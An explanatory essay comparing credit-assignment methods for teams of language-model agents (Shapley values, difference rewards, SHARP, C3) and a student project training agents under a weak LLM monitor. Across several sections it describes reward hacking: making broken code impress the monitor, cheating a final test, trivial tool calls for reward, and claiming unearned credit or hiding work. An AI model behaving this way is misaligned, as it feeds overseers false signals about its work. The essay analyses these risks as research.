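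The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper in game theory. It is the improvement in the team's result when an agent joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Yang and colleagues propose this measure for teams of language models. They call it fair because equally useful agents get equal credit, an agent that never affects the result gets none, and the credits add up to the team's result. An agent that makes the result worse can have a negative value.

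### When either agent is enough, and when the job takes both

Suppose a result is worth 1 and two agents have both done their work. In the first case, they are reviewers, and either could have found the program's only fault alone. In the second, they are a planner and a coder, and each one's work is useless without the other's.

| Credit for each agent | Either agent is enough | The job takes both |
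|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Shapley value | (1 + 0)/2 = ½ | (0 + 1)/2 = ½ |

The reviewers' difference rewards are accurate, because neither check added anything to the other. If tokens carry even a small penalty, each reviewer learns to skip its tests. Once one stops testing, the other's difference reward for testing rises to 1, so training should keep it testing. But if both reviewers learn at the same time, both could stop, at least for a while, and let the fault through.

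With Shapley values, when one reviewer checks, the other earns ½ for also checking and nothing for staying idle, so both learn to check. That suits a user who wants a second check in case the first one fails, but otherwise it rewards wasted work. Yang and colleagues claim that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. In this example, that is true only in the order where the duplicating agent joins second.

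The planner's and coder's difference rewards add up to 2, although their result is worth only 1. This is harmless in training. Shapley values add up to the value of the result, so they can bring back the free-rider problem Holmstrom described in teams when each agent's effort is subtracted from its reward. Suppose the planner's tokens cost 0.6 and the coder's cost 0.1. The job is worth doing because it costs 0.7 and returns 1. With a difference reward of 1, the planner gains 0.4 by working. With a Shapley value of 0.5, it loses 0.1 by working, so it does best to stop.

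The counterfactual baseline depends on how often each agent works. If each agent works 80 per cent of the time and its partner has just worked, a reviewer gets 0 whether it works or stays idle, while the planner gets 0.2 for working and −0.8 for staying idle. Training would therefore push the planner towards working every time.

Ben-Gal and Tong reach a compatible conclusion in general terms. They prove that rewarding an agent with the team's result minus the team's result without that agent keeps the average update pointing towards a better team result, but that using a Shapley value calculated by deleting agents may not. The Shapley value does keep the update pointing that way if a fresh attempt by the same agent replaces each absent agent. If two reviewers always find the fault, their fresh attempts would find it too, so both Shapley values would fall from ½ to 0.

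### Nine agents and a random router

Ben-Gal and Tong also tested a contribution signal in training, using routed teams of Llama-3.2-3B agents on school mathematics problems. They needed to estimate what the router would have earned without a given agent, but training graded only the answer the router picked. So they guessed whether the other answers were right by counting how many answers to the same problem agreed, which avoided running the team again.

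With three agents, the contribution signals did no better than shared reward. Over seven repetitions, accuracy on 1,319 test problems rose by 3.3 and 3.4 percentage points with two versions of the signal, and by 4.6 with shared reward. All four of the researchers' predictions about this training failed.

The researchers expected a larger benefit in larger teams, where shared reward is noisier. Before training, the noise in one agent's updates under the contribution signal was 41 per cent of that under shared reward in three-agent teams, and 9 per cent in nine-agent teams. In the nine-agent teams, three agents stayed untrained and the other six formed two sets of three identical copies. Within each set, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the contribution signal. All the copies saw the same picked answers and rewards, so none could benefit from better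 team luck than the others.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, at five learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. The last column gives the number of copies that collapsed, meaning they ended more than 5 points below the untrained agent.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution signal | Collapsed, in the same order |
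|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0, 0, 0 of 10 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0, 0, 0 of 10 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4, 1, 0 of 10 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6, 3, 3 of 6 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6, 6, 5 of 6 |

The researchers had committed in advance to comparing the signals at the three lowest rates. At those rates, the copy with the contribution signal beat the copy with shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, which chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 tries. With each signal at its own best rate, the advantage was 5.5 points, though the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.1 to 20.0. The contribution signal also beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, but that could be chance. This comparison favoured winner-take-all, because the router picked at random, which removed that signal's bias.

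This experiment measured accuracy and noise, not idleness or reward hacking, and it gave agents little opportunity for either. They didn't exchange work, so no agent could leave its part to another, and a blank answer would have failed whenever the router picked it. The results support the narrower claim that a large team can learn faster when each agent's reward depends less on random variation in the other agents' answers.

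Estimating a contribution can also add more noise than it removes. With a router that had learned to favour some agents, one estimate made the updates 1.9 times as noisy as they were under shared reward early in training and 15.4 times as noisy later, although using the exact contribution would have been much less noisy. Computing the estimate meant dividing by the router's probability of picking an agent, which is very small for agents it rarely picks.

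### A planner and its workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests contribution signals in a more typical workflow, where a planner hands subtasks to workers that use tools. All the agents run on one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. Each agent's reward depends on whether the team's final answer is right, how much the agent contributed, and whether its tool calls worked.

The method, SHARP, is named after Shapley values, but its formula for a worker is a difference reward. The researchers score the final answer 1 or 0, hide the worker's part of the run, score the answer again and take the difference. The planner gets the average of its workers' positive contributions, multiplied by a constant. If one worker contributes 1 and three others contribute nothing, the average is ¼, which discourages the planner from using useless workers. However, a harmful worker counts as zero, the same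 as a useless one.

SHARP averaged 32.56 across four sets of questions, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar system that gives every agent the same reward, and 27.89 for a single trained agent. The abstract reports a larger advantage, 14.05 per cent, because it compares SHARP with multi-agent systems as a group, not just the strongest one. On one set, MuSiQue, the score was 47.00 without contribution signals, 47.60 with a signal for the planner only, 48.00 with one for the workers only, and 50.76 with both.

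The share of useful subagents (those with a positive contribution) rose from 11.03 to 12.96 per cent, and the share of harmful ones (those with a negative contribution) fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent. In the remaining 83 per cent or so of cases, hiding the subagent's work did not change whether the answer was right.

This is close to a measure of idleness, since an idle subagent gets 0. But a subagent also gets 0 if another subagent duplicated its work, or if it did its part well and the team failed anyway. SHARP also trains on this measure, so some improvement in it is expected. The study didn't measure reward hacking.

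### Trying a different message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to measuring an agent's contribution by deleting its work. A coder would never normally receive an empty plan, so its result when given one partly reflects how it copes without a plan. Deletion therefore measures the value of the agent's presence, not the value of one message compared with another the agent might have written.

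C3 keeps the run fixed up to a chosen message, samples alternative messages from the same agent, and lets the team finish from each of them. Suppose the team solves a problem in three of four attempts after plan A and in one of four after plan B. Plan A then gets a reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and plan B gets −0.5. C3 estimates the counterfactual baseline from samples, which suits language models because nobody can list every message a model might write. The method needs a complete record of everything the later agents read, including tool results and stored memories.

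Chen and colleagues trained a pair of agents built on Qwen3-4B, one to plan and the other to solve. Over five repetitions, C3 averaged 82.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 74.5 for a method that gives every message in a run the same score and 69.3 for one that trains a second network to predict each message's value. On GSM8K, which Ben-Gal and Tong used, C3 and the single-score method tied at 93.4.

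The agents in these tests could write only 512 tokens at a time. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, different test problems and one training run per method, C3 improved on the untrained pair by an average of 2.26 points. Some of the larger gain in the 512-token tests may therefore have come from learning to fit answers within the limit.

The researchers measured task scores and how accurately C3 ranks messages, but not idleness or reward hacking. A planner that left all the work to its partner could still get a good score if the partner solved the problem alone. C3 would then give nearly the same credit to every plan, so it would not train the planner to do more.

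### A weak monitor and a student project

The clearest test of whether the choice of credit affects reward hacking is Park's student course project at Stanford, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*. Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B agents to solve programming problems in a group chat. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, acted as the monitor. It read the chat and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which was the only reward. Park ran the real tests separately, without showing them to the monitor, and recorded how much the monitor's average score exceeded the share of programs that passed.

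The experiment compared three ways of assigning credit. In the first, all the agents shared the monitor's score. In the second, the monitor graded each agent individually. In the third, each agent received the change in the score from replacing its own contribution with another attempt. The table gives the results on 50 new problems after 240 training steps, averaged over five repetitions.

| Training | Programs that passed | Monitor's score | Gap |
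|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Team, shared score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Team, individual grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Counterfactual credit had the smallest gap and the highest pass rate. Its gap was smaller than the shared score's by about two and a half standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be pure chance, though there were only five repetitions. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap with counterfactual credit shrank from 0.10 to 0.03.

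However, the agents' programming didn't improve on the new problems. On the training problems, the pass rate rose by 13 percentage points with counterfactual credit and by 15 with the shared score. On the new problems, it was flat or falling in the second half of training for every kind of credit. It stayed at 0.60 with counterfactual credit, which may therefore have prevented a decline rather than taught the agents to solve more problems.

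The small gap is also surprising in theory. The monitor gave failing programs an average score of 0.61, not far below the 0.73 it gave passing ones, and its explanations for the scores included praise for teamwork and presentation. An agent that adds an impressive explanation to a broken program raises this score, so it receives counterfactual credit for the addition.

Part of the explanation may be that Park multiplied each agent's credit by the team's advantage, which is negative for a below-average run. Suppose the advantage is −1 and an agent's message raised the monitor's score by 0.2. The product is −0.2, so training discourages that message, and it would encourage one that lowered the score. Errors like these would make a team worse at raising the monitor's score, which would narrow the gap even if the credit itself were no harder to game. The standard method uses the counterfactual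 credit as the advantage, so repeating the project that way would help to settle whether the credit is harder to game.

Park also looked for free-riding by replacing one trained agent with the untrained model. The monitor's score changed by 0.03 or less in every team, and he concluded there was little free-riding. But replacing a free-riding agent could also leave the score unchanged, so this result can't rule out free-riding.

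### A fair share of a flawed score

Contribution signals divide up a score, so if agents can game that score, the signals can reward gaming. Suppose a coder submits a program that makes the final test pass whatever the totals are. An honest reviewer notices the trick and blocks the program, so the team scores 0. The reviewer's difference reward is 0 − 1 = −1, because the team would have scored 1 without the reviewer.

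Shapley values are no better here. The coder raises the score by 1 if it joins first and doesn't change it if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, ½. The reviewer's is −½. Training on either signal would discourage the reviewer from blocking cheats, and Shapley values would also reward the coder for cheating.

A difference reward pushes agents in the same average direction as the shared reward, but with less noise. Agents therefore learn the task sooner when the score is sound, but they may also learn to exploit a flawed score sooner. Chen and colleagues accept this limit when they call C3 exact only for the reward it is given. Of these four studies, only Park's project tested the objection. Its result goes against it, but the problem with the advantage makes that result hard to interpret.

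Adding further rewards doesn't necessarily help. Zhang hypothesizes that each extra term gives agents another thing to game. Under SHARP's reward for tool calls, for example, an agent that makes no calls gets 0, so it could gain by making one trivial call that works. The main formula averages over an agent's calls, which removes any benefit from making more of them, but the published algorithm sums over the calls without dividing, which would reward every extra call.

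### The cost of imagined results

Computing an exact Shapley value for 20 agents would require the team's results for more than a million combinations of agents. SHARP avoids this by hiding one worker at a time. The standard Shapley value is also defined for a fixed set of agents, which Zhang notes makes it difficult to apply to systems like Kimi's, where the orchestrator decides how many subagents exist.

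Running alternatives can take little compute in a small team. For each problem, C3 generated two plans and four solutions to each plan, a total of 10 messages, while eight separate runs would have taken 16. With the longer token limit, C3 used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than the method with a second network.

The work required rises steeply in longer workflows, because the team must redo all the later steps for every alternative. Trying four versions of every message and finishing the run four times from each would take as much work as 12 ordinary runs for a chain of two messages, 76 for a chain of ten, and about 12,000 for a run of 1,500 steps. Developers could test only a few messages per run, but they would then have no such credit for the other messages.

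More computation may also provide little information. Chen and colleagues split a set of continuations in half and checked whether both halves gave the same ranking of the first agent's alternative messages. With a fixed budget for each message, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. In the longest chain, the first agent's choice of message hardly affected the final answer, so its credit was almost all noise. They trained only the two-agent team, so nobody has shown that C3 improves a team of ten.

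### Claiming credit and hiding work

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that agents will claim unearned credit and hide useful work. This warning applies to these signals too, though the severity of the problem depends on how developers measure an agent's contribution. An agent can gain by describing its work impressively if a judge reads the agents' messages. If developers instead run the team again without the agent, boasting helps it only if the boast changes the team's result.

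Hiding work is harder to rule out. In the earlier example, a coder that completed 4 parts of a program reduced its own share of the reward by writing notes that let a second coder complete 6 parts instead of 4. A difference reward can make writing the notes increase the first coder's reward instead. Without the first coder, the team would complete 4 parts, so the first coder's difference reward is 10 − 4 = 6 with the notes and 8 − 4 = 4 without them.

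This works only if the comparison removes the notes along with the coder. If developers delete only the 4 parts that the first coder wrote, the second coder's 6 parts stay in the program, and the difference reward is 10 − 6 = 4. The first coder then gets no reward for writing the notes, and any penalty on tokens gives it a higher reward for leaving them out. SHARP hides a worker's part of a run but preserves the other agents and their interactions, so it may have this problem.

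None of these four studies counted false claims or withheld work. Park's individual grades come closest to the situation Anderson describes, since each agent could gain by impressing the monitor. Individual grades and the shared score produced the same gap of 0.25, which suggests that grading agents separately didn't reduce reward hacking. The gap doesn't show whether the agents exaggerated their own contributions or learned to make bad code look good, as the teams with a shared score may have done.
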